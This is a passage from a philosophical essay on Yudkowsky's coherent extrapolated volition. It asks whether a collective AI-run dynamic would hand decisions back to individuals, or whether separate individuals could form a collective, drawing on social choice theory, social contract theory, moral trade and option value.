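The difference should shrink as people learn more. Yudkowsky expected his collective dynamic to give way gradually to direct voting by living people, once they knew enough for their decisions to match their volitions fairly well. He was writing about votes on common affairs, but the reasoning applies equally to private decisions. Once Omar understands his barn well enough to choose what his volition would choose, respecting his volition no longer requires extrapolating it.

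## Would a collective hand decisions back to individuals?

A collective might keep the ability to hand decisions back to individuals and never use it. The one-way hatch argument requires only that a collective dynamic can turn into an individual one. Whether it would do so depends on what its members want, how many of them must agree, and who still has a vote when the question comes up.

### The 80% and the 20%

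Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only a fifth of people care about being nice, or would come to care under extrapolation. He thought selfishness would stop the other four-fifths from voting for a world that was terrible for themselves, but they might pass rules that did them no harm and appalled everyone else. His example is a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The majority might also take away the minority's votes, or make sure that those people grew up selfish too.

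The torture rule hands decisions back to individuals. It gives each computer owner a domain in which nobody else may interfere, and it leaves out the victims, who did not exist when the owners voted. A collective could therefore willingly hand decisions back to individuals and cause great harm by doing so.

Taking away the minority's votes would keep the collective in place, but a fifth of its members could no longer change anything, including whether they may leave. Making the minority selfish too would be even harder to correct, because nobody would then want to correct it.

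Yudkowsky's first rules about agreement gave weight to strong objections from a minority, so if a fifth of humanity had strongly objected to losing their votes, they would probably have kept them. But he withdrew those rules because they would have made compromise too hard to abolish, and he wanted to ensure that a strong enough win could rewrite the whole dynamic.

Any majority large enough to release people from collective decisions could also exclude some of them. If 75% of volitions can rewrite anything, a coherent 80% can give everyone a separate domain, but it can also disenfranchise the remaining 20%. If the requirement is 90%, the 20% keep their votes, but they can also block a release that everyone else wants. The programmers could require less agreement for releasing people than for excluding them, but they would then have to define "release", and the torture rule would probably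 fit the definition.

### Voting rules that survive their own use

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a group uses its voting rule to decide whether to replace that rule. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a rule self-stable if a group using it would not vote to replace it.

In their model, n people vote on whether to change something or leave it as it is. The rule is the number of votes, s, that a change needs. When people choose the rule, they do not know what they will want in the later vote, but each has a known probability of favouring change. A person scores 1 if the later decision goes their way and 0 otherwise, and prefers the rule that gives them the highest expected score. Rule s is self-stable if there is no other rule that at least s people prefer to it.

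Which rule people prefer then depends on how likely they are to favour change compared with everyone else. If everyone is equally likely to favour change, everyone wants majority rule, even if that probability is only 1%. Each person is more likely to be in the larger group than in the smaller one, so each wants the larger group to win.

Suppose instead that ten farms share a stream. Six owners are eager for change, and each has a 99% chance of favouring any proposal about the water. The other four are cautious, and each has a 1% chance. If exactly three owners support a proposal, they are almost certainly all eager, so each eager owner has slightly less than an even chance of being among them. If exactly four support it, each eager owner's chance is about two in three. The eager owners would therefore most like a rule that requires four votes and, by the same reasoning, the cautious owners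 would most like one that requires eight.

The ten owners begin with majority rule, which requires six votes. The six eager owners can therefore lower the requirement to four. The four cautious owners then have enough votes to raise it to eight, and the eager owners cannot lower it again. Barbera and Jackson find that seven and eight are the only self-stable rules for this group. Their model does not describe how a group moves from one rule to another, but if the owners think only about the next vote, the eager ones will end up with a rule they like less than majority rule.

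Some groups have no self-stable rule. In Barbera and Jackson's example of five people, three have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, and their favourite rule requires two votes. The fourth has a 3/8 chance and would most like to require three votes, and the fifth has a 3/16 chance and would most like to require four.

| Votes needed now | Who prefers another rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five | 2 |
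| 2 | the two most cautious | 3 |
| 3 | the other three | 2 |
| 4 | all but the most cautious | 3 |
| 5 | all five | 4 |

Wherever these people start, they end up alternating between two votes and three.

An individual dynamic would end these rule changes, because nobody can vote it away. A collective that often changed its rules might at some point need very few votes to adopt an individual dynamic. If enough people wanted separate domains at that point, everyone would have them permanently, including people who would have voted against them a little later. Making it too easy to leave the collective dynamic can therefore cause the kind of lasting regret that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

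Most real groups try to prevent this by making their rules harder to change than anything else. In California, however, school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, while a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favor. Even requiring two-thirds for amendments does not always keep majority rule in place. In a group of sixteen with eleven eager members and five cautious ones, the eleven have the two-thirds needed to change it.

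Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule is self-stable in every group if changing it requires unanimity. It survives because at least one person objects to any given change. If leaving the collective also required unanimity, one contented farm owner could keep all ten farms under common control against the wishes of the other nine.

The model deals with how many votes a proposal needs and does not include the option of giving up voting altogether. But its reasoning also applies to a vote on handing decisions back to individuals. People who expect to win most votes have little reason to give up collective decisions. Those who expect to lose have the most reason to give them up, but they are likely to lose that vote too.

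### Choosing among different kinds of rule

A single-person dynamic could also replace a collective dynamic. Suppose three heirs, Ruth, Omar and Lena, have five plans for their farm. Ruth and Omar both rank them A, B, C, D, E, while Lena ranks them E, B, C, D, A. They use the Borda count, which gives a plan one point each time an heir ranks it above another plan. Plan B wins with nine points to plan A's eight.

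Now the heirs use the Borda count to decide whether to keep the Borda count or let Ruth decide alone. Ruth would choose plan A, which she and Omar both prefer to plan B, so both vote to let her decide, and Lena loses by two votes to one. Omar had only one vote on the change, and by using it to get plan A he helped give up his say in all later decisions.

The rankings come from Koray and Slinko (2006), *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, who use them to explain a theorem from Koray (2000), *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*. Koray asked which rules a group would always choose again if it used them to choose among rules. He assumed that people judge a rule only by what it would select, and he considered rules that treat all options alike and select any option that everyone puts first. With three or more options, the only such rules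 that a group would choose again, whatever its members' preferences and whatever other rules were available, are those that let one particular person decide everything.

The theorem is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's plan than it sounds. He expected people to replace the initial dynamic, so it does not need to choose itself. A final dynamic must be one that people would keep given the volitions they actually have, but not under every imaginable set of preferences.

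Koray's test also includes rival rules that nobody would seriously consider. Koray and Slinko show that some non-dictatorial rules pass if the group first excludes inefficient rivals, such as a rule that may select one plan when everybody prefers another. But someone has to exclude these rivals before the choice begins, and a collective dynamic that could rewrite all its rules could also readmit them.

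When several rules do pass, the result may depend on where a group starts. Koray and Slinko describe nineteen voters for whom four well-known voting rules select four different options. If these voters use any one of the four rules to choose among all four, they choose the rule they are already using. They therefore keep whichever rule they start with, even though nobody's preferences change. Yudkowsky similarly accepted that the first definition of volition might affect the final dynamic. A group could keep a collective rule in the same way, without comparing it with separate domains by any other standard.

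### When everyone agrees

A collective may have reason to keep control of private choices even without a hostile majority. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen imagined two men, one prudish and one lewd, with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. Either the prude reads it, the lewd man reads it, or nobody does.

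The prude would most like nobody to read the book. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because the idea amuses him. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last choice is for nobody to read it.

If each man decides what he reads, the prude will not read the book, since he prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself. The lewd man will read it, since he prefers that to nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. Whichever outcome a group selects, it must either overrule one man's choice about his own reading or reject an outcome both men prefer.

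Sen proved that this problem is general. No rule for making collective choices can handle every possible set of preferences, always follow unanimous preferences, and give even two people the final say over one private matter each. He concluded that following unanimous preferences can have illiberal results.

A collective dynamic that always followed unanimous preferences would therefore not let the two men decide for themselves. It would either give the book to the prude or leave it unread, and either choice would overrule one of them. But both men would prefer the prude reading it to what would happen if each decided for himself. They could perhaps reach the outcome they both prefer by trading, if each could waive his right to decide, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard later proposed.

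The problem arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If neither did, they would have no unanimous preference that conflicted with their separate choices. A collective would then lose nothing by handing the decision back.

Some concern for other people's private affairs is admirable, though nobody would lose much if the prude did not interfere with the lewd man's book. The 20% who object to the torture rule, for example, care about what strangers do with their own computers. A collective that ignored all such preferences would hand decisions back to individuals more readily, but it would also ignore the only people who objected to the torture.

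### Whether to write rights in from the start

Christian Rovner, the reader who was uneasy about the power of majorities, disliked that the design left the 80/20 case open, though at first he could not explain why. He later said he was unsure whether there was a "right thing" at all, but it seemed wrong that the dynamic could coerce particular people so severely. The obvious remedy would seem to be a list of rights in the initial dynamic.

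Yudkowsky answered that Rovner was uncomfortable because he believed certain things were wrong whatever anyone thought of them. A machine can learn about such rights only from people who believe in them. If most extrapolated volitions did not share the belief, enforcing it would give a minority power over the majority. He thought programmers who added a bill of rights would be taking over the world, because their morality would overrule everyone else's.

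He would not want programmers whose morals he hated to build their list of inalienable rights into a machine that governed him, so he would not build in his own list. He also thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

Yudkowsky expected humankind to adopt a bill of rights in the successor to the initial dynamic, and perhaps to make it binding forever. He even predicted that people would later say he should never have put any of these rights to a vote. This does not quite contradict his refusal to choose the rights himself, because he could expect people to condemn some omissions without knowing which ones. But he was prepared to do something he thought humankind would later call wrong to avoid choosing for them.

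Leaving rights out is also a choice, and it favours whoever has the most votes. Yudkowsky was willing to let programmers make other choices on humankind's behalf. He would have allowed them up to three attempts if they disliked what the first was going to do. On a later attempt they might extrapolate an imaginary population of exceptionally nice people, or an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism. Either choice could affect the future more than a short list of rights would.

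The case for guaranteeing people's right to keep their vote is stronger than for most other rights. If a fifth of the voters were expelled, they could not reverse the decision themselves, and Yudkowsky wanted to avoid irreversible steps at the start. Guaranteeing everyone's vote would let more people correct later mistakes, while guaranteeing private property, for example, would settle a question they might want to reconsider.

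Even this right is not neutral, because programmers would have to decide whether a person who made a thousand copies of himself would get a thousand votes, and whether a majority could ever exclude someone who wanted only to hurt others. If they made the right permanent, they could not correct these decisions. If they let a majority of, say, 90% repeal it, a bloc that large could still expel everyone else, though a bloc of 80% could not.

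Yudkowsky did leave some ways to prevent the worst outcomes. The programmers could refuse to start the machine, or appoint a Last Judge who could switch it off. He later considered a check by people who had contributed to building it. He also said he would refuse to help people get certain things even if their volitions coherently wanted them, and added, "I think it proper for a CEV [coherent extrapolated volition] to say the same". Rovner wanted a similar refusal, but Yudkowsky hoped it would come from the extrapolated volitions, while Rovner wanted it to hold even if they disagreed.

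Some later writers would let a machine refuse in this stronger way. In *Position*, a workshop paper about whose values AI should follow, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that AI should solve people's problems competently within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An AI that followed humanity's extrapolated volition would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this "regardless of volition".

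Kazeev and Phan justify the limits by saying that almost any set of goals requires accurate beliefs, honest communication and predictable rules. People can also test for these without asking what the population prefers, for example by comparing an AI's statements with its own estimates of what is true. They concede that choosing such standards reflects a particular tradition.

These limits would give the 20% little protection. A majority could disenfranchise them openly and truthfully, under a law that officials applied predictably and equally to everyone. By lawfulness, Kazeev and Phan mean mainly predictable rules and no arbitrary use of power, and they say that a law can meet this standard and still be unjust. Their argument for fixing honesty in advance also does not show that programmers should fix political rights, because a right to vote has no outside measure comparable to the truth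 of a statement.

Kazeev and Phan also want the limits published in successive versions that researchers, regulators and affected communities can challenge. That would work for today's AI systems, which companies keep retraining. In Yudkowsky's plan, the programmers would have no special role once the machine had started, so people could revise a limit only if the dynamic let their volitions change it. The limit would then depend on volition instead of holding regardless of it.

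### What reflection could change

All three formal results take people's preferences as given, whereas a collective dynamic would act on what people would want after learning and thinking more. Yudkowsky hoped that this learning and thinking would make people kinder than they are in his 80/20 case. He had the impression that most people wish they were better, but he called this reasoning "worthless" because it rested only on intuition.

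In Barbera and Jackson's model, reflection might change how likely each person is to favour new proposals. If it made people more alike, they would come closer to agreeing on majority rule. That rule would then be stable, and few people would expect to lose so often that they wanted to leave. If it divided them into firmer camps, they would be more like the ten farm owners. Barbera and Jackson assume that people's opinions vary independently, but the extrapolated people in Yudkowsky's plan influence one another, so their opinions are unlikely to do so.

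Reflection could also reduce uncertainty. Barbera and Jackson show that a vote on the rule makes no difference once people know what they want on the question. If a proposal has enough support to pass under the current rule, its supporters will not vote for a rule that would block it, and if it has too little, the others will not vote for a rule that would let it through. Once a dynamic had worked out everyone's volition on a question, changing its rules for that question would therefore achieve nothing, and people would have reason to care about the rules only for future questions.

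Koray's theorem assumes that people care only about what a rule selects. On reflection, Omar might object to letting Ruth rule the farm even though she would choose his favourite plan. Koray and Slinko note that Nicolas Houy had studied people who value rules for their own sake, for example because they think dictatorship is unethical. If enough people came to value self-government in this way, they might hand decisions back to individuals even where collective decisions served them better, but they might equally come to value deciding things together.

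In Sen's example, the prude might decide that another man's reading is none of his business. Yudkowsky's formula would then ignore his wish to interfere, because it counts only desires that a person would want it to count. The unanimous preference would disappear, and each man could decide for himself. But reflection could also give people new reasons to interfere, as when someone realises that a neighbour's private hobby is cruel.

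### When the way out is usable

Members would most easily hand back decisions that hardly affect anyone else. Nobody gives up much by letting Omar decide about a barn that only he uses, and everyone gains similar freedom. Even the selfish majority in the 80/20 case would have reason to agree. Yudkowsky guessed that humankind would want a small set of background rules that people could learn and understand, rather than a machine managing every detail of their lives.

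The stream is a harder case, because some people benefit from deciding about it together. If the eager farm owners usually get their way, they would lose something under separate control. The change would therefore happen only if they cared enough about the others to agree to it, or if the others had enough votes to change the rules without them. In either case, the people who want to leave must still have votes when the question arises. A dynamic that let a majority expel people in its first round could remove the option to leave before anyone tried to use it.

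A collective could instead give people private domains and keep the power to revise the boundaries. Members would probably agree to this more readily, since they could test the boundaries and correct a rule that ruined Lena's orchard or let owners torture the minds they created. But the majority could also use that power to take the domains back. Someone who feared the majority would want it to give up the power permanently, and a majority that was unsure would have good reason to refuse, the same reason Yudkowsky gave for starting with a collective.

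## Can separate individuals form a collective by agreement?

The hatch is one-way only if people who start with separate domains cannot later combine them into a common decision. Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that if people wanted to follow a majority, their individual volitions could choose to do so. People form clubs, companies and countries together, and since the seventeenth century philosophers have explained government as something that separate people could create by agreement.

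### Founding an authority by contract

Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau all begin with people who have no common government. In Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), each person agrees with every other to hand the right to govern themselves to one ruler or assembly, provided the others do the same. The ruler then decides nearly everything, including who owns what. In Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), people unanimously agree to form a community and to let its majority decide from then on. Anyone who refuses to join stays as they were, so Locke thought any number of people could form a community without wronging the rest.

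Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), wanted people to place themselves under the general will, which aims at their common good. He distinguished this from the will of all, the sum of what each person wants privately. If the three heirs bargain over the stream, each trying to get the most for one plot, they will reach something like the will of all. To find the general will, they would have to ask what is best for the farm they share. Rousseau held that a citizen who loses a vote was mistaken about the general will, much as Fred was mistaken about the box.

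In all three accounts, separate people create a collective, and in Hobbes's the collective can even redraw the boundaries between them. But none of them starts with boundaries that people can't change, whereas an individual dynamic starts with a machine that already enforces a set of rules, and people can make only the contracts those rules recognise. Hobbes thought promises were mere words unless somebody could enforce them. Here the machine would have to enforce them, so the programmers would need to decide which promises count and whether Omar's later volition could release him from an earlier promise.

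### Selling shares in oneself

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Nozick (1974) describes how people could go from having individual rights to forming a collective with power over almost everything. He believed that a state may protect people from force, theft and fraud, enforce their contracts, and do little else. He wanted to see whether a larger state could arise from that one without violating anybody's rights.

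In his story, some people who want money divide their rights over themselves into many separate rights, such as the right to decide what job they try, whom they marry and what they read, and sell shares in each. At first others buy the shares as a joke, but they soon see serious uses for them. They buy rights to decide which drugs a person may take, how much of his income goes to various purposes, and when he must fight.

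Some sellers find that one buyer or a small group has bought nearly all the rights they offered. Nozick says this is not unjust, because everyone agreed to each step, but the sellers find it intolerable. New sellers therefore limit how many shares any one buyer may hold, and ownership gradually spreads. People then spend their time at shareholders' meetings, deciding matters such as one another's hairstyles. To end the confusion, everyone gathers for three days of trading, and each person leaves with exactly one share in every right over every person, so that a single meeting can decide everything for everybody.

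Young people join by what the shareholders call an even trade. Suppose 9,900 shareholders are alive when 100 youngsters come of age. Each youngster divides himself into 10,000 shares and hands them all over. In return he gets a ten-thousandth of each of the 10,000 people, himself included, which adds up to the equivalent of the one whole person he gave up.

Nozick meant readers to recognise a modern democracy and dislike it. He adds a second story about a slave whose master hands him over to 10,000 people, who eventually let the slave vote alongside them. The slave's vote changes the result only when the others are tied. Nozick asks at which step the man stopped being a slave.

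The share story is a counterexample to the claim that separate individuals can never form a collective. Instead of leaving an escape hatch, the shareholders forbid anyone to withdraw land from the corporation's control. They could still vote to release people, but anyone who wanted to leave on their own would have to abandon the territory.

The story requires that people can sell the rights in question. Block, in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett's definition of an inalienable right as one that its holder's consent alone cannot extinguish or transfer. Programmers might well make domains inalienable, to stop people from selling themselves into slavery or one person from buying everybody. Nobody could then sell shares. If programmers made domains saleable, people could form Nozick's corporation, but one person could also end up owning everyone.

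Almost everyone in the story joins by contract, but the corporation includes the rest by leaving them no tolerable alternative. When a few youngsters refuse to sign, some directors argue that they have already consented by growing up under the corporation's protection, and one argues that the corporation owns them because it owns their parents. Neither argument wins much support. The directors finally tell them that they may not stay and keep to themselves. They may leave, but the only other place to live is Mars, where no settlement has lasted more than six months.

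### Choosing among communities

Later in the same book, Nozick describes a collective that people can leave. He asks the reader to imagine a world to live in and the other people who live there. Each of them may leave for a world they imagine themselves, and the inhabitants of that world may do the same. He calls a world that people may leave in this way an association, and asks which associations would last.

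An association is stable only if it contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off forming their own association. An absolute monarch who exploits the others could not run a stable association, because the others would leave together and form the same association without the monarch. Nozick argues informally that each member of a stable association would receive what he or she adds to it, unless all the members accepted some other principle for sharing. He notes, however, that a group might stay because its members cannot agree on how to divide things after leaving.

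In the real world, this becomes a framework in which people join, leave and run many different communities. A community may have strict collective rules as long as its members accept them. Communities also affect their neighbours, so they need a way to settle disputes. Moving is expensive, people do not know all the alternatives, and some communities may keep their members ignorant of them. Somebody has to protect people's freedom to leave when their community would rather restrict it.

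An individual dynamic could allow all of this. Its members could form as many collectives as they liked, and one collective might include nearly everybody. But no community would control the rules about leaving or disputes between communities.

Nozick defends the framework partly by arguing that nobody knows enough to design a good society. He imagines cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and asks why we should expect to do better. He proposes a filtering process instead, in which people try out many communities, abandon or change the ones they dislike, and copy the ones that work. Yudkowsky also doubts that designers know enough, but concludes that the first step should be collective.

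Filtering works well on communities, because people can compare them and leave the bad ones, but not on the framework, because there is only one. If the framework has a bad rule about what a community may do to its children, people may learn this from experience, but trying out more communities will not change the rule. Nozick's argument is therefore a good reason to let people form different collectives, but not to let programmers make the framework permanent.

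### Waiving rights and trading over morals

People can also cooperate without joining any community. In 1974 Allan Gibbard proposed a rule under which a person waives a right if using it would lead, through other people's rights or unanimous preference, to an outcome he likes no better than the one he would get by not using it.

The rule settles the case of the prude and the lewd man with one copy of a novel. If the prude uses his right not to read it, the lewd man will use his own right to read it. The prude would rather read the book himself, so he waives his right and reads it, as both men prefer. Gibbard proved that rights people can waive in this way never conflict with unanimous preferences.

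People can waive a right only after somebody has assigned it to them. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* summarizes Gibbard's approach as starting with a system that assigns outcomes to individuals, who then hold alienable rights over them. The two men can give up these rights, but they do not write the system that assigns them.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges between people whose moral views differ. For example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animal suffering, and Paul eats meat and cares about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian in return for Victoria giving 1% of her income to fight poverty, and both think the exchange is worthwhile. In another example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. They give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead,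 because both think this will do more good than donations that offset each other.

Moral trade can produce compromises that might seem to need a collective. Ord considers two people who could achieve more by working together on one project, although each would slightly prefer working alone to joining the other's project. They can take turns, toss a coin, or agree that one will join the other's project in return for a donation to a charity the joiner chooses.

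Trust is harder to arrange. Victoria has to believe both that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he would not have stopped anyway. Ord suggests deposits that people forfeit if they break an agreement, which would help with the first problem, but he thinks contract law cannot help with the second. A machine that had extrapolated both their volitions might provide the answer. If Paul's volition turned out to be vegetarian already, Victoria would not need to pay for it.

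The law, or doubt about what it allows, can also prevent a trade that people have agreed to make. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let people in different states swap votes, so that each vote went where it would do more good. Several sites closed because their owners feared prosecution, though a federal court later ruled that such swaps were legal. A site that planned to cancel opposing political donations in 2012 and send the money to charity never carried out a trade, probably because of unresolved questions about election law.

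### What a contract leaves in place

Defenders of Yudkowsky can grant that people would make all these agreements and still say that the choice to start with individual volitions can't be undone. The agreements would change what people do with their domains, but not the rules that created the domains.

In the stream example, suppose the surveyor's rule lets Ruth dam the upper plot. Lena can pay Ruth to promise not to build, and if Ruth keeps the promise, the orchard survives, which is probably the outcome a collective would have chosen. But Lena has paid for something she would have had for free if the surveyor had written the opposite rule, or if the three heirs had decided together. Every bargain starts from what each side can do without one, and the surveyor settled that before the heirs began to bargain.

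Contracts are even less able to change who holds a domain. If people pooled their domains to make room for chimpanzees, the chimpanzees would still live there only with the holders' permission. They could not sign a contract themselves, because the rules would not recognise their agreement. The same is true of an infant, or of a new mind that somebody creates later.

The most serious case is what owners may do to the beings inside their domains. Victoria could protect some animals by paying Paul, but only because she had something he wanted. If the rules let people torture the minds they create, those who object would have to pay each torturer to stop. Some owners with no interest in torture might threaten it to get paid. The objectors could never buy a change to the rule itself, because nobody owns it.

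In the collective plan, as Yudkowsky described it, people's volitions also decide what the machine's code should be, but in an individual dynamic they do not. A contract between Ruth and Lena is a circumstance the code responds to, like rain or a change of ownership. Even a contract among all the owners would change the code only if the code already allowed it.

### The chance that everyone signs

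Suppose the code does allow for it, and the rules change whenever every owner signs. Unanimity is hard to reach even if almost everybody wants it. If each of 10,000 people independently agrees with a probability of 0.999, the probability that all of them agree is:

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

If 10,000 people each independently agree with a probability of 0.999, the chance that all of them agree is about one in 22,000. On average ten people would refuse, and one refusal is enough to prevent unanimity. For an even chance of unanimity, each person would have to agree with a probability of about 0.99993. With eight billion people, the same even chance would require each person's probability of refusing to be less than one in eleven billion.

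The calculation assumes that people decide independently. Extrapolated people who influence one another probably would not, so unanimity could be much more likely than calculated. But a few people with firm convictions would prevent it. For example, some of the 5% of pure libertarians that Yudkowsky imagined would refuse to subject anyone to majority rule, however well they understood the arguments.

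Extrapolation would remove some refusals. If Omar refused to sign an agreement about the water because of his mistake about the barn, his volition might sign it for him. It is doubtful that this counts as consent. Nozick holds that a society people could have agreed to in some imaginary history is unjust if an actual person would not consent to it, unless some other history justifies it. By that standard, his volition's signature does not count as Omar's agreement while the living Omar refuses. But an individual dynamic acts on volitions, so it would have to accept such signatures or treat this decision differently from all the others.

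Other people would hold out for payment. Suppose ten farm owners could build a reservoir worth 60 to them in total, after costs, but only if all ten sign. Whoever signs last can demand nearly all of the 60. If each owner insists on 10, the demands come to 100 and the reservoir doesn't get built, even though every owner would gain from an equal share.

A conditional contract removes the fear of signing first. Each person promises to join if, say, at least 9,000 of the 10,000 do so. Nobody can block the agreement alone, but anyone who expects the others to reach 9,000 has a new reason to stay out, since they can enjoy many of the benefits without taking on the obligations. Requiring everybody to sign prevents this, but it also gives everybody a veto.

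### What most people could do without the rest

Locke would let those who agree form a collective without the others. With the same 10,000 people, there is a better than 99% chance that at least 9,980 would sign. They could pool 99.8% of the resources, vote among themselves, and run almost everything as a collective.

For many purposes the missing twenty would not matter. A coalition of that size could pay for research, insure its members against disaster, and keep most of its land as common forest. It could also change its internal rules by majority vote if its members had agreed to that when they joined. Its members could live a common life while those who refused to join carried on alone.

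The missing twenty would matter wherever one person can spoil the result for everyone else. If someone outside the coalition owns the land at the head of the stream, that owner can stop the water even if 9,980 people downstream have signed. If an outsider tortures the minds he creates, the coalition's own ban does not protect them.

The coalition could try offering these people resources in exchange for their agreement. If ten people refused and each of the other 9,990 gave up 1% of a domain, each refuser could receive nearly ten domains' worth of resources. Most people who were willing to trade would accept. But the offer would encourage others to refuse next time, and it would not work on someone who refused on principle or who valued cruelty more than space.

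Nozick also considers a boycott in which supporters of a larger state refuse to trade or associate with anyone who will not join. The more people take part, the worse it is to be outside, and if the boycott were complete, everyone might join. He thinks it would almost certainly fail in a large society. The refusers could deal with one another and secretly offer members good terms for breaking the boycott, and more members would leave as they saw others profit. A coalition of 9,980 devoted people might hold together against twenty refusers. Even then, the refusers could choose to endure the boycott, and nothing would protect the victims of those who did.

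If neither money nor pressure worked, the coalition would have to use force, which an individual dynamic prevents at every boundary. So a partial coalition can give its members most of what a collective could, but it cannot fix a bad rule for anyone outside it.

### Adding an amendment clause

Whether separate people can form a collective therefore depends on what the programmers write. If domains cannot be transferred and the rules are fixed, people can only make bargains. If domains can be sold, people can combine nearly everything by contract, as Nozick's shareholders did. They need an amendment clause to change the rules for people who have not signed.

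A clause requiring agreement among nine-tenths of all volitions would make the arrangement a collective dynamic. A clause requiring unanimity is a less obvious case. It also combines everybody's volitions into one decision, but it never overrules anyone who has a vote, so a libertarian might accept it. In practice it would almost never change anything. But if the owners ever did all agree, they could use it to replace unanimity with a nine-tenths threshold, which would be Locke's step from unanimous agreement to majority rule.

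Programmers could also limit what the clause covers. If it covered the boundaries between domains but not the list of who has one, people could correct the water rule but could not admit chimpanzees. Membership would still be individual, and any mistake in the membership rule would be permanent. Only a clause that covered every rule, including itself, would remove the one-way step entirely.

With a clause of that kind, people can reach either arrangement from either starting point. Suppose that three-quarters of all volitions can change anything. Whether people begin with a collective dynamic or separate domains, they keep that arrangement until three-quarters of them vote to replace it with the other. If 60% want separate domains and 40% want common decisions, neither side has enough votes, so everyone keeps the arrangement the programmers initially chose.

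The two starts also put different people at risk. Under common decisions, a majority may harm a minority before enough people vote to release the minority, while under separate domains, cruel owners may harm the beings inside their own domains before enough people vote to protect them. The one-way hatch gives no reason to prefer either start here, since people can leave both by the same vote.

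## How much is it worth to keep a way out?

The one-way hatch argument gives a reason to start with the collective but leaves open how strong that reason is. Someone who thinks separate domains are probably right, and doubts a majority would ever grant them, might sensibly give up the way out and start with them. In the 1970s economists worked out how to weigh such choices, mainly for decisions about wilderness.

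### A valley that can be dammed later

A government can dam a valley now, or leave it alone and decide again later. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972) used the example of a hydroelectric project in the Grand Canyon. Economists had written a lot about the costs and benefits of water projects, but almost nothing about what people lose when a landscape disappears. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed how the chance to learn more should affect the decision. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

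Suppose there are two periods. In the first, the dam would be worth 5 and the untouched valley 3. In the second, the dam would be worth 10, while the valley would be worth 20 if its plants turned out to be medically useful and 2 if they did not. The two outcomes are equally likely, and people will learn which is true before the second period starts.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Dam now | 5 + 10 = 15 |
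| Preserve for good | 3 + 11 = 14 |
| Preserve now and decide later | 3 + ½(20) + ½(10) = 18 |

An analyst who compared only the first two plans would build the dam. The third is better because the government can keep the valley if the plants are useful and build the dam if they aren't.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the difference between choosing after learning and choosing before:

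option value = E[max(valley, dam)] − max(E[valley], E[dam]) = 15 − 11 = 4

E stands for expected value, and the formula covers only the second period. The result is never negative, because people who learn more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. It does not depend on people disliking risk.

The value of waiting depends on learning. If nobody would know any more about the plants in the second period, waiting would be worth only 14, and the government should build the dam even though it could never undo that choice. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, therefore lists three conditions for delay to be worth anything: uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to find out more.

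Henry's result, known as the irreversibility effect, is that people who expect to learn more before a later choice should commit themselves less today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for it in an experiment. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

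Few economists have measured option value, and their results vary. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, 158 people wanted compensation for deciding at once, without another year to learn, worth more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

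### A model of the two starts

In the one-way hatch argument, starting with an individual dynamic is like building the dam, and starting with a collective one is like leaving the valley alone. But the government that preserves the valley also decides later whether to build, while programmers who start a collective dynamic leave the later decision to its members' volitions, and that decision may be wrong.

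A simple model, which Yudkowsky did not use, shows how much this matters. Suppose the individual arrangement is right with probability p, and otherwise the collective one is. Ending up with the right arrangement is worth 1 and ending up with the wrong one is worth 0. The model needs three more probabilities:

- q is the chance that a collective start becomes individual when it should.
- r is the chance that a collective start stays collective when it should.
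- s is the chance that an individual start becomes collective when it should.

A low q is plausible because people who usually win votes have little reason to give them up, and s may be above zero because people can combine their domains by contract. The model also assumes that separate individuals never merge when they should not. The expected values are then:

collective start = pq + (1 − p)r

individual start = p + (1 − p)s

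When the individual arrangement is right, the individual start does better by 1 − q. When the collective arrangement is right, the collective start does better by r − s. Weighting each advantage by its probability, the collective start is better overall if

(1 − p)(r − s) > p(1 − q)

which, for r above s, rearranges to

p < (r − s) / ((r − s) + (1 − q))

If r is no higher than s, the collective start is never better. The table gives some cases with r = 0.9.

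| Case | q | s | Start with the collective if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collective usually leaves when it should | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The collective seldom leaves when it should | 0.2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| The collective seldom leaves, and individuals often merge | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

In the first case, someone who is 85% sure that the individual arrangement is right should still start with the collective. If q were 1, meaning the collective always left when it should, anyone less than certain should do the same. The one-way hatch argument is most convincing to people who picture a collective like this.

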